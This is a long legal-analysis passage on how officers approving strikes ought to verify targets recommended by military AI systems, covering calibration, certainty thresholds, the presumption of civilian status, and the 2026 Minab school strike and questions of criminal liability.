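The age of the data is the easiest thing to insist on. It differs from one recommendation to the next, it takes almost no effort to display, and it would have shown the captain that the photograph was a month old. An output without a date resembles the plainly inadequate report in the Hostages case, where the general had a duty to ask for more.

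An approver working alone can't measure a system's error rate, so the army has to measure it and pass on the result. The useful figure is the share of flags that are wrong in conditions like the present ones. If no such figure exists, the approver should at least know that. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, warn that tests may not capture a real battlefield and that simulations can't fully reproduce one. They also describe how Maven began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting tool after operators experimented with it. Testing it on video analysis wouldn't establish how well it works for targeting.

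An approver judging a particular recommendation probably benefits most from knowing when the system fails. Suppose 80% of a system's flags come by day and 20% at dusk, and that 5% of the daytime flags and 30% of the dusk flags are wrong. Overall, 10% are wrong. An approver who knows only that average will trust the system too little by day and far too much at dusk.

An approver needs to know enough to recognise when a recommendation should be checked again, but it would be unreasonable to require every approver to understand how the model computes its output. Similarly, a driver needs to know that brakes work badly on ice but needn't be able to build them.

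### Dorsey's argument, and commanders' old reliance on others

Jessica Dorsey, a lawyer at Utrecht University, argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) that the reasonable-commander standard presupposes a trained person who weighs a changing situation, interprets the law and notices what doesn't fit. Decision-support systems can weaken that judgement while leaving the person formally in charge, which Dorsey considers a more fundamental problem than missing information. A commander may anchor on an early casualty estimate and adjust it only slightly when new facts arrive. Commanders who keep following recommendations may lose the skill of assessing an attack themselves. Long target lists can also create so much time pressure that staff skip verification.

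Dorsey's main concern is proportionality, the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage. Dorsey accepts that such tools can sometimes help protect civilians, but places AI in a longer history of turning this judgement into numbers. One example is the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", the number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike could go ahead without higher-level approval. A commander using this number can easily stop asking whether those deaths are justified in the particular attack.

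One can reply that commanders have always relied on sources they couldn't inspect. They act on an intercepted message, the opinion of an analyst they have never met, or the word of an informer whose reasoning they can't examine. Rendulic decided the fate of a province on very thin intelligence. If the law could accept that, it seems odd to reject a model only because its workings are hidden.

The comparison is fair, but a commander can ask an informer when he saw the weapons and who else was there, and discount the story if the answers are vague. Assaad and Dorsey regard models as ill-suited to military decisions if nobody can question them about their reasoning. Some systems will produce an explanation on request, but even a fluent explanation may not give the real reason for the label. A flaw in a model can also affect every target of a certain kind, whereas a bad informer usually corrupts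 only a few reports.

Unlike an informer, software can be tested on a thousand cases where the army knows the truth and can count the mistakes. This can make up for a good deal of opacity, provided the test conditions are realistic. The reply therefore shows that relying on an opaque system can be reasonable, but it doesn't support relying on an untested one. It also doesn't answer Dorsey's point about anchoring and lost skills, since even an accurate system could have those effects. Experiments are needed to find out how strong they are.

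### Could a commander be at fault for ignoring the system?

Dorsey cites a 2023 article by H. W. Meerveld and colleagues titled *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*. Whether or not that is true in general, "reasonable use of the information available" must sometimes include using a machine's output. If a well-tested system warns that a building is now a clinic and the approver dismisses the warning without looking, the approver has ignored available information.

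It matters whether the output recommends a strike or warns against one. The law of war permits attacks on military objectives but doesn't generally oblige anyone to carry them out. An approver who ignores a correct recommendation to strike may lose a military opportunity but doesn't wrong any civilian by holding fire, whereas ignoring a correct warning *not* to strike can kill people. A warning needn't be very reliable to deserve attention. If a second look takes five minutes and the commander has the time, a reasonable commander takes it even when only three in ten such warnings are right.

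The duty is weaker for an army that doesn't own such a system, since on Quéguiner's view a poor army needn't buy sophisticated equipment. If an army has a tested tool for spotting civilians, leaving it switched off is much harder to justify.

### If everyone relies on the machine

The reasonable commander is imaginary, and people tend to imagine someone like the commanders they know. If all of those commanders accept the system's recommendations within seconds, doing so may come to look reasonable, and whatever practice the technology had made normal would then meet the standard.

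Software needs precise settings where the law uses open words such as "doubt" and "feasible". Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that once armies have chosen those settings, the standard will probably move from a commander's good-faith judgement towards statistical certainty at levels fixed in advance. Vestner expects commanders to come to think in the same terms even when they work without AI, partly because it is simpler for an army to use one set of definitions throughout. Vestner thinks this could make the law more definite. The forecast is based on what programmers need and doesn't show that any court has changed the standard.

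Courts haven't always let common practice decide what is reasonable. In 1932 an American appeal court considered two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, which would have let them hear the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply receivers, but the court still held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device. In the Hostages case, killing civilians in reprisal was policy throughout the German command in the Balkans, and this did not make it lawful. That practice was far worse than careless checking, but the judges plainly didn't treat what the defendants' fellow officers did as the limit of what the law could require.

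The warehouse case gives the same result. Suppose no captain in the army ever searches the aid officers' database. The search would still take two minutes and would still have saved six people, so it is just as worthwhile. The captains' failure to search shows that the army trained them badly, and perhaps that this captain deserves less personal blame.

When commanders generally rely on a system for a good reason, such as repeated tests in similar conditions that have shown few wrong flags, their reliance is some evidence that a newcomer may trust it too. Additional commanders who trust the system because everyone else does, or because the pace leaves no time for anything else, add no evidence.

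The objection is stronger in practice than in logic. Few of these decisions reach an independent court, and when an army investigates itself, it will naturally ask officers who trained on the same system whether they would have approved. Customary law also follows state practice, so if enough states openly treated a score above some threshold as sufficient verification, and others didn't object, the legal standard could change. An approver would then need to know little more than whether the score had passed the threshold, and most of the protection for civilians would depend on where the army had set it.

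## How sure the approver must be

An approver is often still uncertain even after a reasonable search. Additional Protocol I has two rules for that situation. Under Article 50(1), an attacker must treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Article 52(3) covers objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether such an object is serving the enemy's military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't. Neither article specifies how much doubt is needed for its rule to apply.

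Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, point out in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the rule on objects leaves out installations, means of transport and communication facilities, because people don't ordinarily use these only for civilian purposes. The rule also concerns only how the enemy is using an object, so it doesn't protect a house that an army wants to destroy because of its location. If a system flags a lorry, the driver is still presumed civilian under Article 50 if there is doubt, even though the lorry is not.

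States that joined the treaty have narrowed the rules further. Britain's declaration, reproduced in ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, limits the rule on persons to "substantial doubt" that remains after the commander has assessed the information. Norway's military manual calls for weighing the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Denmark's has a section on cases where the presumption doesn't apply. Nasu and Watts conclude that the rules apply only when indications about a target are mixed.

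That reading causes problems when the indications reach the approver through software. Suppose a system finds nine indications that a building is a barracks and one that it is a clinic, but the screen shows only "barracks". The approver can't see that the indications are mixed and may feel no doubt. As in the warehouse case, judging by the screen alone would reward the army for showing less, so it makes more sense to ask whether a reasonably well-informed person would have doubted.

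### The American reversal of 2023

The United States long rejected any duty to presume civilian status. In the 2015 edition of its Law of War Manual, the Defense Department said that customary law contained no such presumption, though the department ruled out attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". It argued that a presumption would require more certainty than combat allows and could encourage fighters to hide among civilians.

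On 31 July 2023 the Department reversed this position. Commanders and other decision-makers now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. According to a footnote, the presumption doesn't bring courtroom rules of evidence into combat, and the Department stressed in its announcement that commanders could still act on good-faith assessments. The revision also added a subsection on feasible precautions for verifying targets, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. No later revision seems to have replaced this text, since Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of the Minab school strike, still cites the paragraph on the presumption.

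Many military lawyers disliked the change. Nasu and Watts object that the new text goes further than the Protocol because it applies even where nobody has any doubt, so soldiers must start by treating everything around them as civilian. Duke University's *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) contends that the change could endanger civilians and warfighters alike. The old manual's worry about fighters hiding among civilians is legitimate, but it would count against any rule that protects civilians, since every such rule gives fighters a reason to look like them.

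A complaint that is harder to answer comes from a military lawyer writing in the same Articles of War series, who asks how to advise a commander under the new text when some doubt almost always exists and the adviser can't say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, also found that the changes created confusion about how to apply them.

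The two versions of the rule can lead to different results when an approver has a label but no supporting information. On Nasu and Watts's reading of the Protocol, a bare label presents no mixed indications, so the rule on doubt may never apply. Under the American text, the approver needs information that points to a military objective, and so must decide whether a bare label counts as information. The separate duty to verify applies under both versions. It is unsettled whether customary law requires states outside the Protocol to apply a presumption. The Red Cross's study of customary law doesn't list one as a rule, though its commentary offers some support for the idea.

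### Reasonable belief, near certainty and other formulas

Lawyers and armies use several phrases for how certain an attacker must be. Some state the law, while others are instructions a government has given its own forces.

| Formula | Source | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable belief | Law: the Galić judgment, and an expert manual on air and missile warfare | Reasonable grounds to believe that the target is military |
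| No substantial doubt | Law, as Britain reads Article 50 | An assessment that leaves at most minor doubt |
| Reasonable certainty | Policy: American rules of engagement | A positive identification of the target before firing |
| Near certainty | Policy: White House limits on some strikes | Almost no chance of having the wrong target |

Under the air and missile manual, which a group of experts wrote at Harvard, a commander must have reasonable grounds to believe that an ordinarily civilian object "has become and remains" a military objective before attacking it. The word "remains" means that old information alone isn't enough. Ted Richard, a US Air Force colonel, proposed a version that requires a "good faith belief" instead. That standard would be much easier to meet, because an approver who sincerely trusted a poor label would satisfy it.

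None of these phrases has an official percentage. "Near certainty" is clearly the strictest, but it would be hard to show that "reasonable certainty" is stricter than "no substantial doubt".

A government can also withdraw a policy standard much more easily than states can change a treaty. The Hill reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had President Trump's approval to repeal earlier limits on airstrikes and raids. The directive widened the range of people American forces could target, although the law had not changed. An approver trained under a strict policy therefore needs to know which of its rules the law also requires.

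Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* argues that the law itself may require near certainty in some settings, such as strikes far from any recognised war zone. It cautions that its analysis may be less relevant to battlefields where violence reaches a high scale and tempo. If this is right, the legal standard depends on the situation.

### Should the threshold move?

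*Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) disputes the idea that the law sets a single threshold of certainty for attackers, though many lawyers talk as though it does.

One argument for a single threshold is that Article 50 refers to doubt about a person but not to the target's value. The proportionality rule does mention military advantage, so the drafters could have included it in Article 50 if they had wanted to. A fixed threshold is also easier for soldiers to apply and for investigators to check afterwards. But no single threshold suits every situation. Soldiers under fire couldn't defend themselves if they had to be as sure as planners who have prepared a raid for months, and lowering the threshold for everyone would let planned raids kill people whom another day of watching would have saved.

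Supporters of a moving threshold start from the premise that errors in both directions do harm. Let $H$ be the harm of attacking a civilian by mistake and $V$ the harm of holding fire against a real target. If the target is real with probability $p$, attacking has an expected harm of $(1-p)H$ and holding fire has an expected harm of $pV$. Attacking does less harm only when

$$p > \frac{H}{H+V}$$

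If a mistaken attack is nine times as bad as holding fire, the threshold is 90%. If the target will still be there tomorrow, holding fire does little harm, so $V$ is small and the threshold rises towards 100%. No treaty contains this textbook decision rule, but Norway's manual follows the same reasoning in words. So does the lawyer William Boothby, who writes that an object's dubious character may justify attacking it when the alternative is to suffer a surprise attack. In a later post in the Articles of War series, Schmitt called it sensible to accept that some doubt doesn't always rule out an attack.

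The formula is troubling, however, because it can require less certainty to attack a more important target. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance that one man is a senior commander and a 70% chance that another is a lookout. Letting a commander escape is worse, so the formula may permit an attack on the first man and forbid one on the second. If both are civilians, the first could be killed because he resembles someone important. And if wrongly holding fire is four times as bad as a mistaken attack, the threshold falls to 20%, which would let an army attack someone who is probably a civilian.

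Vestner expects software to lead armies to define doubt as a number, and proposes that the required certainty never be set below 50%, because the uncertainty would then exceed the certainty. The threshold can otherwise vary with the situation, the target and the expected civilian harm. Vestner gives 80% as an example of enough certainty.

A threshold that varies fits state practice better, since the British and Norwegian positions are hard to reconcile with a single number. But an army should lower the threshold only to avert an immediate danger, such as a vehicle speeding towards a checkpoint. The target's supposed rank is a poor reason to lower it, because Article 50 protects a person from being treated as a target at all, and a target's value becomes relevant only later, in the proportionality assessment. If the army sets its thresholds before a campaign, the approver doesn't have to invent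 one in a hurry.

### Proxy features and where to set the bar

Lavender reportedly used changes of phone and address to classify people. These are proxy features, signs that tend to accompany the fact that makes someone a lawful target. Wolf points out that even a uniform is a proxy. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, and the uniform is only good evidence that they do.

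Where fighters wear no uniform, a system can combine many weak signs into stronger evidence. Wolf imagines ten signs, where someone who shows only one is barely more likely than anyone else to be a fighter, but someone who shows all ten might have a 90% chance of being one. With nine signs, the probability might be 80% for one combination and 75% for another, so counting signs isn't enough. A feature can also lower the probability. If an armed group has almost no women, learning that the person is a woman might cut the probability from 90% to 0.1%.

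The army then has to decide how close a match to require. In Wolf's illustration, 99% of the people who fully match the profile are real targets, but requiring a full match misses half of all real targets. If the army accepts a 90% match, it finds more targets but also flags more civilians.

Wolf gives no figures for the looser profile, so the second row of this table is invented, as is the total of 10,000 fighters.

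| Match required | Fighters found | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5,000 of 10,000 | 51 | 99% |
| 90% | 8,000 of 10,000 | 421 | 95% |

When the looser profile lowers the list's accuracy from 99% to 95%, it adds 3,000 fighters and 370 civilians. Civilians therefore make up 11% of the added people, compared with 5% of the whole list. An approver who knows only that the list is "95% right" will be too confident about the people who barely made it onto the list.

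Wolf expects the commander to weigh missed targets against wrongly flagged ones. But the person who approves a strike often had no part in setting the threshold, and can't tell from the screen whether the army chose 90% because it had weighed the harm to civilians or because it wanted a longer list.

### When 95 doesn't mean 95%

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the system is right. About 95% of the people who score 95, for example, should be fighters. To test this, an army has to collect many cases in which it has learned the truth, group them by score, and count the fighters in each group. If 150 of 200 people who scored 95 were fighters, the score really means 75%, and the group contains 50 civilians instead of the expected 10. A badly calibrated system can still rank people fairly well. An approver can therefore conclude from an uncalibrated 95, at best, that this person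 is more likely to be a fighter than someone who scores 80, but not whether either of them meets a legal threshold.

Calibration can also fail when an army moves a system to a new place. Wolf describes a system trained where most of the fighters belonged to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another. It may learn to treat membership of the first group as a sign of being a fighter. If the army then uses it where civilians belong to that group too, many more of the people given the same scores will be civilians. The army may be slow to notice, because it seldom learns for certain whom it killed. Just Security warns that software can give an outdated classification "a false aura of analytical confidence", and an untested percentage has the same effect.

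### A 95% score and no other evidence

In this invented case, an army has tested its system well, and a score of 95 does mean a 95% probability. The system gives that score to a man who has moved house four times since the war began, often changes his phone and belongs to a chat group with a known fighter. Nobody has seen him armed, no informer has named him, and no intercepted message shows him giving or taking orders. He sleeps at home every night. May the approver agree to a strike on him?

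The argument for agreeing is stronger than it may seem, because armies already act on informers, and an informer who was right 95 times in 100 would give the approver the same odds. Requiring witnesses doesn't make civilians safer if the witnesses are wrong more often than the software. Soldiers also shoot at strangers because of a uniform, knowing nothing else about them.

Courts have nevertheless been uneasy about relying on odds alone. In 1945 the highest court of Massachusetts heard the case of a woman who said a bus had forced her car into a parked one at night. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company had a licensed route on that street. The court ruled against her because it held that favourable odds weren't enough.

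One explanation for the unease is that the man would probably have the same score of 95 if he were a civilian. He would probably still have moved four times because of the bombing, and he would still have had the same phones and chat group. An informer's claim to have watched him carry weapons is different, because if he were a civilian there would probably have been nothing to watch. The informer may be lying, but questioning can expose that. The score is the same for all 100 men who fit the pattern, so it can't help the approver pick out the five who are civilians. An approver who agrees to 1,000 strikes on such scores should expect about 50 of them to be aimed at civilians.

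The comparison with uniforms is also weaker than it looks. Soldiers wear a uniform partly so that others can recognise them. Civilians can avoid the danger by not wearing one, but they have no way to avoid matching a pattern that the army keeps secret.

A tested score of 95% is well above Vestner's example of 80%, and it could plausibly meet the legal threshold of reasonable grounds for belief. But the approver must also do everything feasible to verify the target, and here that is easy. The man comes home every night, so the army can watch him for a few days and may learn whether he is a fighter or someone who keeps fleeing the bombs. The option to wait also raises the threshold under the formula. If a mistaken strike is 50 times as bad as the delay, the approver needs a probability of about 98%, so 95% is too low. The approver should refuse for now and ask for surveillance.

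The answer could change if the approver had no way to check and waiting would lead to deaths. Rejecting a well-tested score only because it was statistical would then be hard to justify to the people who would die as a result. Such cases are probably rare, because someone who poses an immediate danger is usually doing something others can see, which is evidence about that person in particular.

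## The Minab school strike: which checks were missed

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during morning lessons. The United States appears to be the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Minab's prosecutor gave a count of 156 and Iranian state media 168, while *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) gives at least 175.

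The building had once belonged to a naval base, and American records still listed it as part of one.

### From naval base to school

The school shares a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which the United States could lawfully attack. Just Security dates the school's separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016. In those years the watchtowers were removed, and the school gained a fence, three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt and blue and pink decoration on its walls. Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, gives a narrower date, writing that satellite images showed the organisation's researchers a wall going up between February and September 2016.

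The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies American commands with target data, didn't change its entry for the building. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool wasn't connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

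Central Command's officers produced strike coordinates from the DIA's classification, reportedly without comparing it with current images or intelligence. The New York Times found that the imagery was seven years old, as The Decoder also notes. If so, it dated from about 2019, some three years after the wall went up, and may already have shown the wall. A newer picture might therefore not have helped unless someone used it to check whether the building still belonged to the base.

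Accounts of the strike differ. The UN mission found that two munitions hit the school a short time apart, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The first hit the lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. Just Security describes three missiles. In its account, the principal had taken the pupils to a prayer room and was calling parents to collect them when the second missile hit that room.

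Amnesty International UK reports that guided weapons hit the school and 12 structures in the compound next door. An approver could have correctly confirmed that the Revolutionary Guard still used the compound, and the missiles would still have hit the school. Someone had to check each building separately. Kumar also describes an impact on the roof of a medical clinic inside the compound. A clinic normally keeps its legal protection even on a military base, so "part of the base" may have been an inadequate description of the clinic as well as the school.

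### What the two main inquiries found

A preliminary American military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, and the New York Times reported in March that the inquiry had traced the error to outdated DIA data. The Pentagon then opened a 15-6 investigation, the army's term for a fact-finding inquiry that a commander orders. A general from outside the chain of command involved led it. On 19 May Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded that the investigation had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The Pentagon has not released the findings, although it had finished the investigation by June, according to Iran Herald's *Critics fear U.S. may bury the truth of Minab*, which relays a Guardian report.

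Outsiders know this investigation mainly from what officials have told journalists. Their accounts agree that the record was wrong and nobody corrected it, but don't establish who was supposed to correct it or who decided the old data was good enough.

In July 2026, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated, according to Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026). Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster, so its version needs some caution. But if commanders did see such warnings, they knew their data might be old.

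The UN mission is a panel of three independent experts that the Human Rights Council set up in 2022. For its September 2026 report (A/HRC/63/61), its investigators interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, videos, photographs and weapon fragments. They wrote to the US government three times and got no reply. The mission concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike next door.

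The mission attributed the strike to a failure of verification. In a passage quoted in *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission notes that credible civil society organisations had reached the same conclusion. They considered "failures in target verification, including reliance on outdated intelligence" the most likely explanation. The mission therefore relied partly on what others had worked out from public evidence, and it had nothing from inside Central Command. Its agreement with the leaks is some confirmation, but less than two inquiries with separate access to the files would provide.

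Anzalone, writing for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, summarises the mission as finding that the United States "intentionally targeted" a school building. That wording is easy to misread as meaning that someone knew children were inside. The mission's published reasoning does not require that anyone knew this, and a ship's crew can deliberately aim at a building they believe is a barracks.

The American government has rejected the report. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, and a White House spokesperson said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Neither statement, as quoted there, addresses whether anyone checked the target.

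Court cases have begun, though they may not settle this either. A civil court in Tehran held its first hearing for the families in November, according to Press TV's *‘They never came home’* (2026), but the court has no practical way to obtain Central Command's files. Iran says it has also submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026). Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault* (2026) describes a separate American suit in which the plaintiffs argue that the president needed approval from Congress to start the war. A judge could decide that without considering how the military verified its targets.

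### The changing account of AI's role

Early on, officials said AI was unlikely to have caused the error, although investigators were still examining whether a mapping system with AI had contributed. In March, Human Rights Watch asked Congress to hold a hearing on how the military distinguishes civilians from fighters, including the role of automated systems.

The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. These reports make it likely that AI shaped the target list that day, but they don't establish that AI put the school on it.

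The Los Angeles Times shifted attention to older technology: an unread note, unconnected systems and a database that people update by hand. Some targeting experts told the newspaper that more AI could help. For instance, software could compare the target list with Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Then, in September 2026, Bloomberg reported overreliance on the Maven system.

These accounts can all be true. If Maven displayed the DIA's label correctly, the software worked as intended, and an official could honestly say that AI hadn't caused the mistake. Wherever the label came from, users could still have over-relied on the system by assuming that a target on a modern, well-organised screen had been checked recently.

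The strike could have happened without AI. The officers would still have had the wrong entry, and the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after reportedly relying on an outdated map. AI may have mattered more through the number of targets it produced, because a staff that receives 1,000 suggestions in a day has less time for each. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether that happened here.

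The person approving the strike would have found the false label by checking the building's current state, whether the label came from a model or from a clerk ten years earlier.

### The checks that could have caught the error

The times in this table are rough estimates rather than findings of any inquiry.

| Check | Who could have made it | Rough time | Feasible before the strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
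| Compare the building with a recent satellite image | Analysts at the DIA or Central Command | Minutes if an image exists, days if a satellite has to take one | Yes |
| Look the place up on public maps and the web | The same analysts, or the approver's staff | 5 to 15 minutes | Yes |
| Find the analyst's 2019 note | Anyone with access to the tool | Minutes with access, months to connect the systems | Yes for the Pentagon, perhaps not for an officer at Central Command |
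| Correct the database entry during a review | Analysts at the DIA | Under an hour | Yes |
| Formally vet the intelligence behind the target | Central Command and the intelligence agencies | Hours to days | Yes, for a fixed target in a planned campaign |
| List the schools and clinics near targets in Minab | Staff who work on preventing civilian harm | Days | Yes, before the war |
| Reassess after the first missile | Whoever controlled the next launch | Minutes | Unclear |

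The most important checks were of satellite imagery and the school's online presence, because neither required secret sources or access to another agency's system. Just Security notes that the building's conversion was visible in commercial images and open mapping data. Reuters found years of public online activity by the school, whose website had photographs of girls in uniform.

An image would have given an analyst reason for doubt, and the analyst could then have identified the building with a web search. The image alone might not have been conclusive, because a wall shows that a site was divided but not how each half is used, and a military base can have a sports field. But even without the search, a new wall, public entrances and a playground would have been enough to raise the presumption that the building was civilian.

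An enemy could also put up a website for an invented school to protect a base. Faking years of photographs of pupils would take some effort, though, and an analyst who suspected it could ask for more surveillance. Searching for a target online may reveal an interest in it. These risks hardly justify skipping the search, since an analyst can search discreetly and confirm the result.

There was probably time to do this for every target. If looking at an image and searching the web takes 15 minutes per target, 1,000 targets take 250 hours, or one working day for about 31 people. If each target contains ten buildings that must be checked separately, the same 31 people need about two working weeks. That is a real burden, but an army able to strike 1,000 targets in a day can presumably assign 31 analysts to check them. The school had also been there for a decade, and the United States and Israel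 chose when to attack.

Just Security argues that using data this old is hard to reconcile with doing "everything feasible" when the target is fixed and the area can be observed. Whether the area could be observed is open to question, since flying a drone over Iran before the war could have been dangerous and might have revealed the attack. But checking a commercial satellite image or searching the web would not have required a drone.

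Under American doctrine, formal vetting is an optional process for testing the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it started formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected profession and said that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

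The legal review was a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A military lawyer takes part at each level of the targeting process, but a lawyer who received the DIA's classification would have reviewed the target as a naval building, which the US may legally attack.

Kumar asks whether the school was on a "no-strike list", the military's register of places it must not attack, and why nobody consulted the list if it was. The teams the Pentagon had set up to reduce civilian harm might have helped, but ProPublica found that 90% of them had gone since Pete Hegseth became defense secretary. Those cuts may not explain the strike, because the wrong entry had also survived the years when the teams were in place. To catch the error, they would have had to check this building in particular.

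Planners could also have struck at night, a precaution that didn't depend on spotting the error. The strike fell on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, whereas at night the building would probably have been almost empty. Timing doesn't verify a target, and planners may have chosen the hour for surprise. But when they can't be sure about a building, they can at least choose a time when a mistake would kill fewer people.

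As for the last row, the later missiles may have been in the air before anyone could see the damage from the first. Just Security calls for the investigation to establish whether the launches were programmed in advance without any human reassessment. If a controller had video of the school after the first explosion and time to intervene, the failure was much worse than an outdated database entry.

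### Intent, recklessness and negligence

Lawyers can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether anyone committed a crime, because crimes usually depend on what a person knew or intended. For example, an officer might approve a strike on a building that turns out to be a school.

- If the officer knows it is a school and wants to hit it, the officer acts with *intent*.
- If the officer has seen a warning that the record may be out of date, realises that the building may be civilian and approves anyway without good reason, the officer is *reckless*.
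- If the officer never thinks about the age of the record, although a careful officer would have, the officer is *negligent*.

An officer who makes every reasonable check and is still deceived has done none of these things. Recklessness, unlike negligence, requires awareness of the risk, so a screen that doesn't show the age of its data also makes recklessness harder to prove.

### Breach of the duty to verify, or war crime?

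A state can break the duty to verify in Article 57 even if no one had a guilty mind. Just Security considers approving a strike on a fixed site without current intelligence a separate violation from hitting a civilian building. More than 100 US-based experts in international law took a similar view in April. Their joint statement, as Kumar reports it, called the strike a likely violation and said it could be a war crime if those responsible had been reckless.

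American officials have some grounds to dispute even this, because their Law of War Manual states that "mere poor military judgment", such as a mistake that kills civilians, doesn't by itself violate the duty to take precautions. But that defense applies much less well if nobody looked at the evidence than if an officer studied it and misread it, and the reporting so far suggests that nobody at Central Command looked.

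Whether the strike was also a war crime depends on which law one applies. Just Security relies mainly on the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined. The relevant crime is intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects, and the treaty generally requires both intent and knowledge. No individual in the chain appears to have known the building was a school, so a targeting mistake "falls well short" of the crime.

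Kumar relies on customary law, under which, according to the Red Cross, people can commit war crimes recklessly as well as intentionally. The Yugoslavia tribunal supports that reading. In the Delalić case of 1998, its judges accepted that they could infer intention from excessive risk-taking, and in Galić they held that someone who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully". The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of a person who shells a town while taking a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians. Kumar acknowledges that scholars disagree, and that in the American military "willfully" generally means on purpose.

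The UN mission described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence", and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had launched an indiscriminate attack with "the requisite mental element of recklessness". This conflicts less with Just Security's analysis than the headlines suggest, because Just Security finds no evidence of intent, and the mission's finding of recklessness doesn't depend on anyone having known that the building was a school. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission's report isn't legally binding.

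Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, reads the finding as one of reckless failure to verify, but thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. A sceptical reader would want more in at least two places.

The word "indiscriminate" normally suggests firing without caring where the shells land, but these missiles hit the building the Americans aimed at. In law, the term also covers attacks that aren't directed at a specific military objective, and a school isn't one. The American officers could answer that they did direct the attack at a specific objective and were wrong about what it was. If an attack based on that mistake counts as indiscriminate, so does nearly every strike on a wrongly identified building, and only the mental element separates a crime from an error.

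Much therefore depends on the evidence of recklessness, which is also incomplete. The wall, the website and the ten years all show that the error would have been easy to find, which is strong evidence of negligence, perhaps gross negligence. Proving recklessness also requires showing that somebody knew of the risk and took it.

A commander might have been aware in a general way of the risk that target data was outdated. The Los Angeles Times reported that American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, so people in the profession knew that entries become outdated. A senior officer who knows this and still orders hundreds of first-day strikes without fresh checks is taking a risk with the people who now live or work in the targeted buildings, even if the officer has never heard of Minab. Courts may hesitate to convict someone for such a diffuse risk.

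The warnings that CNN reported would make the case considerably stronger. According to Just Security, commanders were unlikely to be liable for their subordinates' acts unless someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. A general alert that Iranian target data was old wouldn't be that specific, but it would show that the commanders knew of the danger and chose to go ahead. How much it strengthened the case would depend on what it said, how many targets it covered and why the commanders bypassed it. Amnesty International USA calls the strike an intelligence failure at best, but a reckless and indiscriminate attack if the military knew that a school stood beside the compound and didn't take all feasible precautions.

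The public evidence nearly establishes a breach of the duty to verify, but none of it supports an intention to kill schoolchildren. Recklessness is plausible, and the Pentagon has the documents that could prove or disprove it.

### Dereliction of duty

An American prosecutor would find a war crimes charge awkward anyway. The federal war crimes statute covers soldiers and civilians, but excludes collateral damage and deaths from a lawful attack. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for American service members, doesn't list war crimes as such, so prosecutors must use ordinary offences like murder or manslaughter. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer, has said these offences fit targeting decisions poorly.

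Just Security proposes Article 92 of the Code instead, which makes dereliction of duty an offence. A prosecutor must prove that the accused had a duty, knew of it, and failed to perform it, whether wilfully or through negligence. The court can infer that the accused knew of the duty from their post and training. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the accused meant to hit a school, or even considered that they might.

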